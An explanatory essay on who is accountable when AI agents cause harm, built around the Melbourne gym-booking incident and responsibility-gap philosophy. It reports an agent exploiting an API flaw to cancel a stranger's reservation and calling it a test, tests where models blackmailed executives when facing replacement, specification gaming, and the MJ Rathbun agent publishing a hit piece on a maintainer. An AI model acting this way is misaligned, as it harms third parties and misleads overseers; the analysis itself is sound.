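# Accountability for AI-driven outcomes across the chain of objective, delegation and action

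## What accountability means when an AI agent chooses the steps

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser or an email account, to pursue a goal. Someone states the goal, and the agent works out most of the steps. Accountability is the question of who has to answer, and to whom, when one of those steps does harm. Lawyers, philosophers and students of government developed concepts of accountability for people and organisations long before AI agents existed. A clerk who exceeds instructions can explain why, lose the job and pay damages. With an AI agent, the person who stated the goal did not choose the harmful step, the companies behind the software usually knew nothing of the task, and no court can hold the software itself liable.

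A minor incident in Australia contains nearly all of the difficulty.

### The gym booking

On 10 August 2026, Australia's ABC News reported that a man's AI agent had interfered with his gym's booking system. The man was in Melbourne, according to Gupta (2026) in *Melbourne gym hack shows what happens when AI agents meet weak security*. He was using OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets an AI model act through outside tools, with Anthropic's model Claude. The Next Web retells the incident most fully in *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*.

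The man asked the agent to book him into a popular class. The agent found that the booking software accepted reservations months further ahead than the gym allowed. According to most accounts, it made some of these reservations, but according to *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* (Tom's Hardware), it only offered to. The man was also fourth on a waiting list and asked whether the agent could move him up. The agent cancelled the reservation of the person in first place, which moved the man to third. It then told him that the API, the interface through which other programs send commands to the booking system, did not check who was cancelling whose reservation, and it described the cancellation as a test.

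He told the agent to undo it, but it could not. The booking system did check identity when someone made a booking or joined a waiting list, so it rejected the agent's attempt to put the stranger back and returned a 403, the standard web code for a forbidden request. The stranger would have to rejoin at the back. In an apology quoted in The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website*, the agent said it should have used a dry run, a rehearsal that changes nothing, instead of a live command. The man then had the agent draft an email telling the software provider about the flaw, and approved it with "Yeah, send it". Nobody appears to have contacted the person who lost the place.

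All of this comes from one ABC news report, which relied on the user's account and his messages with the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber-security agency, said on 11 August that the user had not explicitly approved the removal, but it was also relying on the ABC. The booking-software company told the ABC that it does not discuss specific security matters, and Anthropic did not respond. The user works for a firm that sells AI products to businesses, and Information Age, in *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, noted that many readers doubted the story for that reason. The identity of the model is also a little uncertain. Willison (2026) names it as Opus 4.6, a version of Claude, but OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that the exact model had not been specified.

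The retellings also disagree, more importantly, about the order of events. In Sharma's *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (2026) and AUSCERT's *Week in review* (2026), a bulletin for security staff, the user first asks about the waiting list and the agent then cancels the stranger's place. In the most detailed Next Web version, the agent cancels the place unprompted, before the user asks.

### The parties and the parts of the chain

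Five parties had some connection with the lost place.

| Party | In the gym case | What it could control |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Anthropic | How the model tends to behave when it finds a security flaw |
| Developer of the agent software | The makers of OpenClaw | Which tools the model can reach, and whether the program stops to ask |
| Deployer and principal | The user | The request, the access, the choice of software |
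| Owner of the affected system | The gym and its booking-software provider | Who may cancel a reservation |
| Injured third party | The person first on the waiting list | Nothing |

The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an AI agent acts, and the deployer is whoever puts it to work and sets its permissions. In this case, one man was both. In a company, the firm will often be the principal, while an IT department deploys the agent and a manager approves its use. The two developers were also less closely connected than a customer might assume, and neither supplied the whole system. OpenClaw is not an Anthropic product, and according to The Next Web, Anthropic had cut Claude subscribers off from it in April because of the cost of running it.

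These parties' actions fall into four parts. The objective is the result the principal asks for, within limits that are stated or understood. In the gym case, the principal asked for a place in a class, then for a better position in a queue. The principal did not state the limit that mattered, which was to leave other customers alone, but would not have stated it to a human assistant either.

Delegation is the grant of authority to pursue an objective by steps that the principal does not choose one by one. People set the goals, constraints and permissions, and the agent carries out actions over time (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The agent's permissions are what the software technically allows, which can be more than its scope of authority, meaning what it is entitled to do. In the gym case, the interface let the agent cancel anyone's reservation, but the user had the right to cancel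 only his own, so he could not give the agent the right to cancel other people's.

The action is what the agent then does, and its route is the sequence of intermediate steps between objective and outcome. In this case, the route included using a flaw that the user did not know existed. Remedy is what people do afterwards to help those harmed and prevent a repetition, which can mean stopping, undoing, compensating, explaining or correcting. The attempt to undo failed, the email about the flaw may have led to a correction, and the stranger got neither an explanation nor the place. The user's approval of that email is the only sign-off, meaning a recorded human approval, in the published account. The agent had already used the flaw without asking.

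The same division of labour appears in far more serious incidents. Axios looked at dozens of AI security breaches in 2026 for *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* and found that "humans defined the objective while the agents improvised the means".

### Responsible in which sense?

People who argue about fault in such a case often mean different things by "responsible". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer examines in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because of his role. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, in the sense that he caused it. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning that he had the mental capacities of a normal adult. A court held him legally responsible, and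 he was also morally responsible for the deaths. The captain said the winter storms were responsible. This makes sense as a claim about causes, since a storm can sink a ship, but a storm can't be blamed or fined.

Causal responsibility in the gym case is therefore easy to assign. An engineer at the security firm Illumio told Information Age that the user's goal was the trigger, the AI's autonomy the accelerant and the broken authorisation the vulnerability. If any one of these had been absent, the stranger would probably have kept the place. The agent and the missing check both count as causes, whether or not machines have minds.

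Philosophers commonly hold that causing an outcome doesn't make someone morally responsible for it unless they had some control over it and knew, or should have known, what might happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion. If they had no reason to expect an explosion, they still caused it but may not be to blame. The gym user is in a similar position, though he is harder to excuse because he worked in the AI industry and had been trying out the agent for months. Some writers argue that nobody meets the conditions in cases like this, which leaves a responsibility gap.

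Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to bear a penalty. It can exist without moral fault, and it varies with the branch of law. Discussing other incidents, the law firm Sparke Helmore notes in *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* that Australia's computer offences require proof that a person intended the unauthorised access or modification, which could be hard to show where an AI model acted on its own. Another firm, Mallesons, in *Agentic AI*, expects Australian organisations to be liable in many cases for what their agents do, under consumer, contract, privacy or negligence law. Both can be right about the same event, because an agent's step might involve no crime by anyone and still leave a business owing money.

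### Accountability needs someone to answer to

Recent work on AI agents has adopted a definition of accountability that Bovens gave in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of European Union institutions. He defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor, a superior or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and reach a judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Accountability in this sense differs from fault and liability, because a person can be at fault, and even liable, without having to explain anything to anyone.

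Each element excludes something that commonly passes for accountability. Transparency is not enough, because it does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine the published information. Control is not enough either, because a manager who gives orders directs conduct in advance, whereas accountability looks back at it. Consequences must be possible, though they need not follow and can be as informal as bad publicity. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from merely passing on information.

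The definition only partly fits if the agent itself is the actor. The agent told the user what it had done, answered his next request with a technical explanation and generated an apology. But it could not face consequences, because a fine or a ruined reputation means nothing to a program. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, uses a similar test (a forum must be able to request information, discuss it and impose sanctions) and concludes that too much of today's AI fails it. An agent's messages can be evidence, but somebody else has to answer for what it did. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) asks for a reliable path from each action to the agent that took it, and from that agent to a definite legal person. Without the second link, an investigator could see everything an agent does and still have nobody to take to court.

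The gym case had such a person because the user told his story to the press, and the ABC was in effect the forum. The user answered its questions, though he didn't have to, and was mocked by some people online for it. The booking company declined to go into detail, and Anthropic did not reply. The person with the best claim to ask questions apparently did not know there was anything to ask about.

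Bovens also describes accountability in a chain of delegation. Voters delegate authority to representatives, who pass much of it to ministers, who pass it to civil servants, and each group must account to the one that delegated to it. Everyone in the middle is an actor towards those above and a forum for those below. An AI agent at the bottom of the chain can receive the work and report on it, but it has nothing to lose by reporting badly, so the duty to account has to rest with someone higher up.

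Bovens calls the difficulty of picking that someone the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to an outcome, a forum can hold to account the organisation as a whole, its head, any member it chooses, or each person for their own contribution. In the gym case, the parties did not belong to one organisation and had no common head, and holding any one of them to account for everything would be as unfair as Bovens thinks it usually is in government. That leaves holding each party to account for its own contribution, which nobody can assess without deciding how much of what happened to examine. *No One to Blame* (2026) applies the definition to agents such as OpenClaw and draws on earlier work in which several actors, including developers and users, explain a system's design, use and outcomes to several forums.

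### What to judge

Whoever has to pass judgement on harm by an AI agent, whether a court, a regulator or an employer, can take one of three things as the object of that judgement:

- the last human act before the harm;
- the agent's harmful step;
- the whole chain, from objective through delegation and action to remedy.

Judging the last human act is attractive because it always identifies a person and something that person actually did. According to The Next Web, the security researcher Florian Roth took roughly this approach, arguing that the user asked to reach the top of the list when no legitimate feature could put him there. Engadget, in *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*, objected that he had only asked for a gym class and could hardly have been expected to add that the agent should not hack anything. Roth was judging the user's question about the waiting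 list, while Engadget was judging his original booking request. The retellings disagree about which came last before the cancellation, so on this approach the user's fault depends on the order of two messages. In either order, the approach leaves out his earlier decision to run an agent that could send live commands without asking, and everything the developers and the booking company did.

If we judge the cancellation itself, the order no longer matters, because removing a stranger from a queue was wrong whoever had asked for what. The Australian Signals Directorate treated the incident as specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its objective by a shortcut that defeats the intention behind it. The agency's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the example of an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime that disables security updates to avoid reboots. Specification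 gaming is a good account of what went wrong, but it does not identify anyone who could answer for it. The agent cannot, since, as the technology lawyer Hayden Delaney told the ABC, "only a legal person can be liable at law". Nor does the cancellation show where to look next. Steinberger's view was that any agent software could have done the same and that the latest models from the leading companies usually refuse, which points towards the model. A TechRadar writer cited by The Next Web thought the gym's system should never have been so easy to break. When an unforeseen step should count against the person who delegated the task depends on what that person authorised, which cannot be determined from the step alone.

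Judging the whole chain divides accountability among several parties. The user has to explain why he let an agent act on other people's systems without a check, and why he only emailed the software provider when the agent had given him an identifier for the person it removed. The makers of OpenClaw have to explain why the program did not pause before a step it could not reverse, and Anthropic has to explain why its model treated a live cancellation as a test. The booking company has to explain the missing check, and was probably the party best able to reinstate the stranger. These are questions, not yet findings of fault, and some may have good answers. Judging only the last human act or the harmful step would miss the failure to tell the stranger anything, because that failure came after both.

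One drawback of the wider view is that it needs evidence from every party, and in the gym case two of them gave the ABC almost nothing. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies in four other countries warned in May 2026 that long chains of delegation and fragmented logs make it hard to tell which component or design choice caused an error. Responsibility can also be diluted. When five parties contributed, each can blame the next, and a user who would have admitted to asking a careless question may decide that the software was at fault. The chain also has no obvious beginning. One could trace this one back to the model's training, or to the advertising that presents booking things as a natural job for an agent. Even after looking at the whole chain, we would still need a way to weigh a careless request against a missing line of code.

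## Whether anyone is responsible for what an AI agent chose

Dividing responsibility among the parties in the gym case assumes that someone is responsible, but a well-known argument in the philosophy of technology concludes that there may be no one who is. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) introduced the argument about machines that learn, and *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applied it to weapons. Both papers long predate software that can book a gym class on request, but their argument is still the usual starting point when an AI system does something that its makers and users did not intend.

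### The argument

In outline, it runs like this:

- A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
- Nobody has that control or knowledge over what a learning machine does.
- The machine itself cannot be responsible.
- So nobody is responsible for what the machine does.

Matthias argues that an ordinary machine's operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by setting out what the machine will do in normal use. Someone who burns down the house with a normal candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. No manual can list what a learning machine will do, which upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that adapts to the building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, at great cost to the business. The manufacturer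 can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Learning by trial and error also makes some errors unavoidable, so this one doesn't prove bad workmanship. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility.

Sparrow imagines an AI-directed aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft made no targeting error and its orders were clear, and a human pilot who did the same would face a war-crimes charge. Sparrow argues that nobody can properly be held responsible. The programmers may have warned the military that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. In any case, a machine that learns can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commanding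 officer ordered the mission, but punishing the officer would be unfair if the machine really chose its own targets. Punishing the machine fails too, because Sparrow assumes that punishment has to make the guilty party suffer, and he finds it hard to imagine a machine suffering in a way that a victim's family would recognise. He believes a just war requires somebody to answer for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

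### Control over what?

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, accepts that responsibility requires control but argues that the commander has it. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if there is an order such that the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations if the commander gave it, and in none of them if the commander did not.

Suppose a commander sends an autonomous aircraft to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, without staying in contact. In a slightly different situation the aircraft would have picked another target or none, so the commander does not control whether it bombs a particular one. The commander does control whether there is any risk of a bombing, since the aircraft would stay on the ground without the order. Himmelreich argues that control over this "probabilistic outcome" is enough to satisfy the control requirement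 for responsibility. He compares the commander to a killer who uses a machine that kills one of two victims at random. The killer has no control over which victim dies, but nobody would accept that as an excuse.

Because the killer wants someone dead while the commander may have good intentions, Himmelreich adds a case in which a mountain-rescue commander sends rangers to save an injured climber. The climber and a ranger die. The rescue commander wanted everyone to live and may not deserve blame, but still has to explain why the risk was worth taking.

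The gym user is in a similar position. He controlled whether an agent that could send live commands went to work on the gym's system, though not whether it would cancel the first person's reservation. That makes it reasonable to ask him for an explanation, but it does little to show that he is to blame. Almost anyone who sets something in motion controls a risk in this sense, including someone who lends a neighbour a ladder. Himmelreich says that blame also depends on other facts, such as what evidence the commander had and whether the risk fitted the commander's role, so most of the disagreement is about knowledge.

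Matthias sets a high standard for knowledge. In a footnote, he says that statistics about how many lifts run close to their optimum do not help assign responsibility, because they do not guarantee against errors. People do not usually reason this way. A haulage firm that knows tired drivers crash more often cannot excuse itself by saying it didn't know which driver would crash. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, call the control and knowledge conditions a red herring, because evidence from cognitive science shows that people face very similar limits in understanding and controlling their own behaviour. If those limits excused everyone involved with an AI system, they would also excuse much ordinary human conduct.

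Today's AI agents also differ technically from Matthias's machines. His lift learns while it works, so its manufacturer could never have tested it in the state in which it failed. The model inside an AI agent normally learns before release and does not change during a task, so the developer can test the same model that customers will use. Its behaviour is still hard to predict, because nobody can work it out from the model's internal numbers and because the agent will meet websites and files that no test included. According to *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, some authors now attribute the gap to opacity or complexity, whether or not the system learns. This version of the argument is easier to apply to AI agents, but it leaves developers with more to explain, since they decided what to test and when the results were good enough.

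### Whose choice was it?

Sparrow's argument depends on a strong sense of "autonomous", in which an agent's actions originate in it and reflect ends it has in some sense chosen, so nobody else can be responsible for them. He does not claim that unpredictability alone rules out holding someone else responsible. If a weapon merely goes astray sometimes, as artillery does, he accepts that the officer who fires it is responsible, and he put the autonomous weapons of 2007 in that group.

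The gym agent took a surprising step towards a goal the user had given it. In Sparrow's terms, that seems closer to a stray shell than to a soldier with a private agenda, although the comparison is imperfect because a shell does not look for ways round an obstacle. Sparrow expects machines to occupy an awkward middle ground, which he compares to that of child soldiers. Children can make decisions that their commanders do not control, but they are too young to bear responsibility for them.

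Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, also reasons from the example of a child and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. An adult and a child rob a bank on the adult's initiative. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, while the adult supervises and would step in if necessary. We would hold the adult responsible. Nyholm thinks that automated cars and military robots are like the child in this story, because people set their goals, watch how they perform and can stop or modify them. He therefore sees little doubt that some human is responsible and considers it much harder to say which one. To find out, he would ask:

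- who supervises the machine;
- who can start it, take over from it or stop it;
- whose preferences it follows;
- who is best placed to observe what it does;
- who understands, at least roughly, how it works.

The two examples differ in supervision. Sparrow stresses that nobody controls child soldiers once they are on the battlefield, whereas Nyholm's bank robber has an adult standing by. Nyholm's answer therefore depends on how well the agent is supervised, and in the gym case there was little supervision. The user started the agent and could presumably have switched it off, but he learned about the cancellation only after it had happened. Applying Nyholm's questions to the same step also leads to different people. The agent was following the user's preferences about the class, while the makers of OpenClaw had determined whether the program would pause to ask. Nyholm describes a similar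 split in the use of a privately owned automated car, where the traveller sets the end and the manufacturer determines the means, and he leaves open how to divide responsibility between them. He also accepts that genuine responsibility gaps could appear if people lost control of a machine and could not stop it.

A few philosophers reject the premise that a machine cannot be responsible. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, mentions Daniel Tigard, who thinks that some kinds of responsibility may suit some machines, and Christian List, who compares certain AI systems to group agents such as organisations. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges Sparrow's claim about punishment. Even if they are right, this would do little for someone harmed by an AI agent today, because the agent, unlike a company, owns no property from which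 to pay damages. Blaming the software may not satisfy anyone either. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* cites Danaher's observation that people are generally unsatisfied with blaming agents that are unlike humans.

### Tracing the fault back

Tracing theories of responsibility hold that someone can be responsible for an outcome they could not control at the time if it resulted from something they did control earlier. Hart's sea captain may have been too drunk to save his ship when the storm came, but he had chosen to drink. With an AI agent, the earlier choice is usually the decision to delegate this task to this agent with this much access.

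Matthias nearly concedes the point in another footnote, where he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual did not properly warn of their dangers. He sets this aside as a different matter, but for a tracing theorist it is the central issue.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci goes further than most in holding people responsible for decisions they delegate to machines. In an example that Danaher adapts from him, a hospital's managers who must divide money among treatments for different illnesses leave the decision to a machine, and something goes wrong. The managers would have been responsible had they made the allocation themselves, and Di Nucci sees no reason why using a machine should reduce their responsibility at all. Danaher disagrees, arguing that a decision to delegate can be blameless even when the resulting choice is open to criticism. Two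 parties who take a dispute to an arbitrator, for example, may be making the best available decision, and the whole purpose of an arbitrator is to separate that decision from the ruling that follows.

Danaher seems to be right that delegation is sometimes blameless. This limits tracing, which can assign blame for an outcome only if an earlier decision was itself faulty. If an agent had a good record on similar tasks, its permissions were narrow and someone had checked how it handled mistakes, the decision to use it was probably reasonable, and nobody can be blamed through tracing. The gym user has a weaker defence against blame, because he let an agent send live commands to someone else's system.

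Luck also complicates responsibility. Suppose two equally careless people give the same agent the same access to the same badly secured booking system, and only one of them ends up displacing a stranger. On Himmelreich's account, both are responsible for the same risk. People who accept "resultant moral luck", the view that outcomes can affect a person's responsibility, may put more blame on the one who displaced the stranger. The two cases necessarily differ on compensation, because only one of them has a victim.

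In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens try to avoid the search for fault by proposing that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous machine does. They call this "blank check" responsibility. It ensures that someone is always responsible, and it weakens Sparrow's complaint about unfairness because that person volunteered. The proposal is less convincing if the person is a middle manager who was told to sign, or who had no idea what the agent might do.

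### Does it matter if nobody is to blame?

Tigard, as Danaher summarises him, thinks much of this discussion is confused. If we can trace the harm to a human, there is no responsibility gap. If we cannot, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame, then nobody is. People accept this when lightning burns down a barn, and it is a mistake to demand that somebody be to blame in such a case involving a machine.

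Himmelreich defines a responsibility gap as a case in which an agent that cannot bear moral responsibility does something nobody is responsible for, although a human who did the same thing would be responsible. He notes that this definition also covers animal behaviour, and questions whether and why such gaps are a moral problem. Peter Königs has raised the same question. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* lists both Himmelreich and Königs among the philosophers who challenge or deny the gap.

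Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think the term "responsibility gap" covers at least four problems with different causes.

| Gap | What is missing | How AI can open it |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Nobody could individually have predicted or prevented the harm |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons and actions to others | A doctor cannot say why the system reached a diagnosis |
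| Public accountability | Public officials who can explain decisions to a forum | A government relies on a private supplier's system that is hard to scrutinise |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and act on it | Engineers or managers consider only the technical benefits |

Tigard's argument works best against the culpability gap. Even if nobody deserved blame for the lost place in the gym class, the stranger could reasonably want to know what had happened, and the user or the gym could have told them. Not doing so was a failure of moral accountability, and they could have put it right without a theory of machine autonomy.

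An AI agent also differs from lightning in a practical way, because people design, operate and regulate it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that if these people can easily avoid blame, they have less incentive to prevent harm, and victims are less likely to receive compensation. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* reports that many ethicists reject the idea of blameless AI accidents because it seems to leave the injured with no moral right to compensation. But victims can be compensated even if no one is to blame. Danaher describes a European Commission report on automated vehicles that lists a compensation gap separately from a culpability gap. A law that makes a company pay without proof of fault closes only the compensation gap.

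Danaher himself argues that we should welcome some responsibility gaps. He has in mind tragic choices, in which two obligations conflict and neither outweighs the other, as when a doctor has two patients and can save only one. Whoever decides may feel guilty and attract blame whatever they do. A machine feels no distress, so handing it the choice could spare people this burden, provided we do not then trace the choice back to them. Danaher adds that the system must be reliable and take account of the competing moral considerations, and that people must not delegate so often that they lose the habit of moral judgement.

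The obvious danger is that companies will describe convenient decisions as tragic ones. Danaher discusses Rubel and colleagues' criticism that Facebook cited the complexity of its advertising system to avoid responsibility for antisemitic ads. He replies that we should do our best to prevent such abuse. His argument has little bearing on the gym case, because the agent faced no dilemma when it found the stranger at the top of the list. It should plainly have left the stranger alone. The same is true whenever an agent deletes files or enters a system that it should have left alone.

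### Nobody at fault, or several people partly at fault

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that the culpability gap predates learning machines. Bureaucracies and companies had long produced such gaps through what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which several people may be partly at fault but none deserves the full blame. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem in government in 1980, and Helen Nissenbaum later applied it to computing.

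The problem of many hands differs from the gap that Matthias describes, although the two can look the same to the victim, who hears in both cases that nobody will take responsibility. An investigator with perfect evidence would find that everyone had acted reasonably in Matthias's kind of case, but would find several small failures by different people in a case of many hands. Better evidence and clearer duties therefore help with many hands, but they can't identify a culprit in Matthias's kind of case, because there isn't one. Matthias notes that society already has another answer for genuine accidents. If a remotely controlled Mars vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm, nobody is at fault and everyone shares the loss, through means such as taxes and insurance.

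On the published facts, the gym incident looks like a case of many hands. The missing identity check, the agent software's failure to pause and the user's choice to let it run such commands without approval each look minor, but that does not mean everyone behaved well.

Harm caused by an AI agent can probably usually be traced to human decisions that an investigator can examine, because an agent can only do damage through access that somebody gave it or a weakness that somebody left open. One incident isn't enough to establish how common this is, and it is easy to imagine a case where nobody is responsible. A careful user might run a well-tested agent on a properly secured system and still suffer harm from a flaw that nobody had discovered.

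The two problems can also combine. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe an automated car whose behaviour depends on a driver, a manufacturer, separate suppliers of digital systems and machine learning, data from other drivers, and agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. Each of these people and organisations may have a legitimate excuse for not foreseeing an avoidable crash. The number of people involved then helps to produce the culpability gap, even if the car is not autonomous in Sparrow's sense.

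### The argument in 2026

Recent writing about AI agents tends to merge the two problems. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) use the title phrase for a situation in which an AI system's ability to take consequential actions outpaces the means of attributing responsibility and remedying harm. They argue that this happens because no single actor controls every link in the chain, agents act faster than people can intervene, and existing legal and ethical norms do not fit the ways agents fail.

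The point about links in the chain restates the problem of many hands. Speed is a more important addition, because it undermines Nyholm's picture of a supervisor who can step in. Someone watching an agent delete a database may see what is happening and still be too late to stop it. Medsker and Virmani also include remedy in their definition of the problem. Matthias and Sparrow were looking for someone to hold responsible, so finding that person would have answered their question. Under the newer definition, part of the problem would remain if everyone knew who was to blame but nobody could restore what the agent had destroyed.

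Medsker and Virmani are especially critical of the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that runs without a prompt at each step, while philosophers who follow Kant use it for a rational being that can give itself moral law, which no current AI system can do. They argue that confusing the two meanings makes "the system acted autonomously" sound like a complete explanation and draws attention away from the people who trained the system, set its permissions and authorised its use. This is a good reply to anyone who applies Sparrow's conclusion to an ordinary software agent, but it doesn't establish fault, because human decisions lie behind every machine accident, including those for which nobody is to blame.

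Filler (2026) raises a similar worry about the military in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*. For Filler, the most pressing ethical risk is that commanders, under pressure from rivals who might decide faster, will use AI systems as a pretext for giving up their own responsibility for judgement. On this view, the responsibility gap is partly created by people. An officer who expects the blame to fall on the machine has less reason to question its recommendations.

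BCG's *What Happens When AI Stops Asking Permission* (2025) cites a survey by the consulting firm and MIT Sloan Management Review in which 69% of executives agreed that holding agentic AI accountable for its decisions and actions requires a new approach, though they may not agree on what that approach should be. The survey's wording makes the AI the party that has to account for itself. A manager who took it literally might spend a lot of effort questioning and correcting the software, while nobody asked the manager why it had been given the job.

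## The objective: what the agent was asked to achieve

Asking a manager why an AI agent had a particular job only helps if people can agree on what the job was. That can be hard, because an agent rarely works from a single instruction.

*AI and the Law* (Law Commission of England and Wales, 2025) gives the example of a person who tells an agent to plan and book a holiday. The agent breaks the goal into steps, such as choosing a destination and finding accommodation, and then makes the bookings. If a travel company offered this agent to its customers, the agent would be working under at least five layers of objective when it picked a hotel.

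| Layer | Who sets it | In the holiday example |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer of the model | A tendency to finish tasks and please the user |
| Developer's rules | Developer of the model or the agent software | Do not deceive people |
| Standing instructions | Deployer | Prefer the company's partner hotels |
| Request | User | A week by the sea for under £900 |
| Subgoals | The agent | Find a cheap flight, then a hotel near the airport |

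Training differs from the other layers because it isn't written as an instruction. The developer adjusts the model until it tends to behave in ways that score well, and that tendency may not be quite what the developer wanted. The other layers mostly reach the model as text, including the agent's own plans and notes. The agent may read these back hours later and follow them much as it would follow a person's instructions, so it can spend a long time on a goal that no person wrote.

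Suppose a company's AI agent books a customer a hotel that is an hour from the beach. There are several true answers to the question of what the agent was told to do. The customer asked for the seaside, the company's standing instructions were to use its partner hotels, and the agent's own plan was to find somewhere near the airport. To avoid blame, the company could quote the customer's request and leave out its own instructions.

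Developers usually intend some layers to override others, so that a rule against deception holds whatever the customer wants, but this does not always work. The Law Commission describes tests in which AI models handled simple business tasks for a fictitious company. When the company said it would replace the models, or changed its objectives in ways that conflicted with their assigned goals, some models blackmailed fictional executives or leaked information to competitors, even after being expressly told not to. A written prohibition is good evidence of what a company wanted, but it does not show that the prohibition affected the agent.

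### Result, means and limits

An objective includes a result, the means the principal would permit, and the limits on those means. The gym user would presumably have permitted only means open to any customer, such as booking early or waiting for someone to drop out, but did not state the limit that mattered.

Nobody can state every limit in advance, and a human assistant fills the gaps with knowledge of law and manners. Leaving a limit unstated is therefore not careless in itself, but becomes so when the principal has reason to doubt that the agent will observe it anyway, for instance because the agent has ignored similar limits before. Permissions alone cannot fill the gaps, as the gym case showed.

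### Meeting the words and missing the point

Specification gaming, the kind of shortcut that the Australian Signals Directorate saw in the gym incident, happens because the goal people give a machine is usually a stand-in for what they want. For example, a researcher who wants a system to play a game well may reward it for points. If the system finds a way to collect points by breaking the rules, the reward encourages it to do so. The Law Commission notes various examples of AI systems "hacking" games like this. The same thing can happen with a customer's request or a subgoal that an agent has set itself.

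Not every harmful action is specification gaming. The Law Commission imagines a domestic robot that injures an infant while cleaning. The robot might have mistaken the infant for rubbish, which would be an error of recognition. Or it might have calculated that the home would stay cleaner if the infant could not make a mess, which would be specification gaming. In the example the cause is unknown, so it is unclear whether to fix the robot's vision or its goal.

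Businesses have had comparable trouble with much simpler software. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) mention ride-sharing algorithms that were given the goal of maximising profit and urged drivers to relocate to create artificial surge pricing. They also mention a tool for writing product reviews that turned users' vague guidance into specific false claims.

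Whether the ride-sharing case counts as specification gaming depends on what the company wanted. If its managers wanted profit by fair means, the algorithm defeated their purpose. If they would have been happy with artificial surge pricing, it did what they wanted and only the passengers lost out. The instruction to maximise profit would be the same in both cases. A company that blames specification gaming is therefore making a claim about its own intentions, which it has an obvious interest in making.

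### The MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, an engineer and volunteer maintainer of the library, rejected it under a policy that requires human contribution, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*. The agent replied with a link to its own blog, where an article of about 1,100 words called Shambaugh a hypocrite and accused him of keeping AI agents out of open-source software. Cyber Magazine's *MJ Rathbun* (2026) quotes a passage that speculates about his psychology and claims the agent's work had threatened him.

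Most of the evidence comes from Shambaugh's series of posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent's public activity on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, ran without a break for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The agent published the attack eight hours in. It later posted an apology but left the attack online.

The news site Ars Technica covered the episode with quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to Shambaugh. Its reporter apologised, and the site retracted the article. Shambaugh considered this an example of the system working, because readers knew whom to complain to, which they did not in the case of MJ Rathbun.

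According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the agent's operator came forward in mid-February but stayed anonymous. The operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, the same program as in the gym case, and used models from several providers so that no one company could see everything it did. The operator had told it to find bugs in scientific projects, fix them and submit the fixes. The operator had also told it to schedule its own reminders for almost everything and to blog about its work, which meant the operator didn't have to receive messages about it.

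The operator's messages were mostly five to ten words long. They included "what code did you fix?" and "respond how you want". When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". After the agent reported the negative reaction to the attack, the operator told it "you should act more professional".

The agent also had a personality file, SOUL.md. OpenClaw supplies a default version for users to adapt. MJ Rathbun's version began by calling the agent a "scientific programming God". It instructed the agent to have strong opinions, champion free speech and not let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" it. The section headed "The Only Real Rule" prohibited being an asshole and leaking private information, then added "Everything else is fair game." The file ended with an invitation for the agent to rewrite it.

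Shambaugh was struck mainly by how ordinary the file was. Getting a model to misbehave often requires elaborate tricks to get round its safeguards, and the file contained none.

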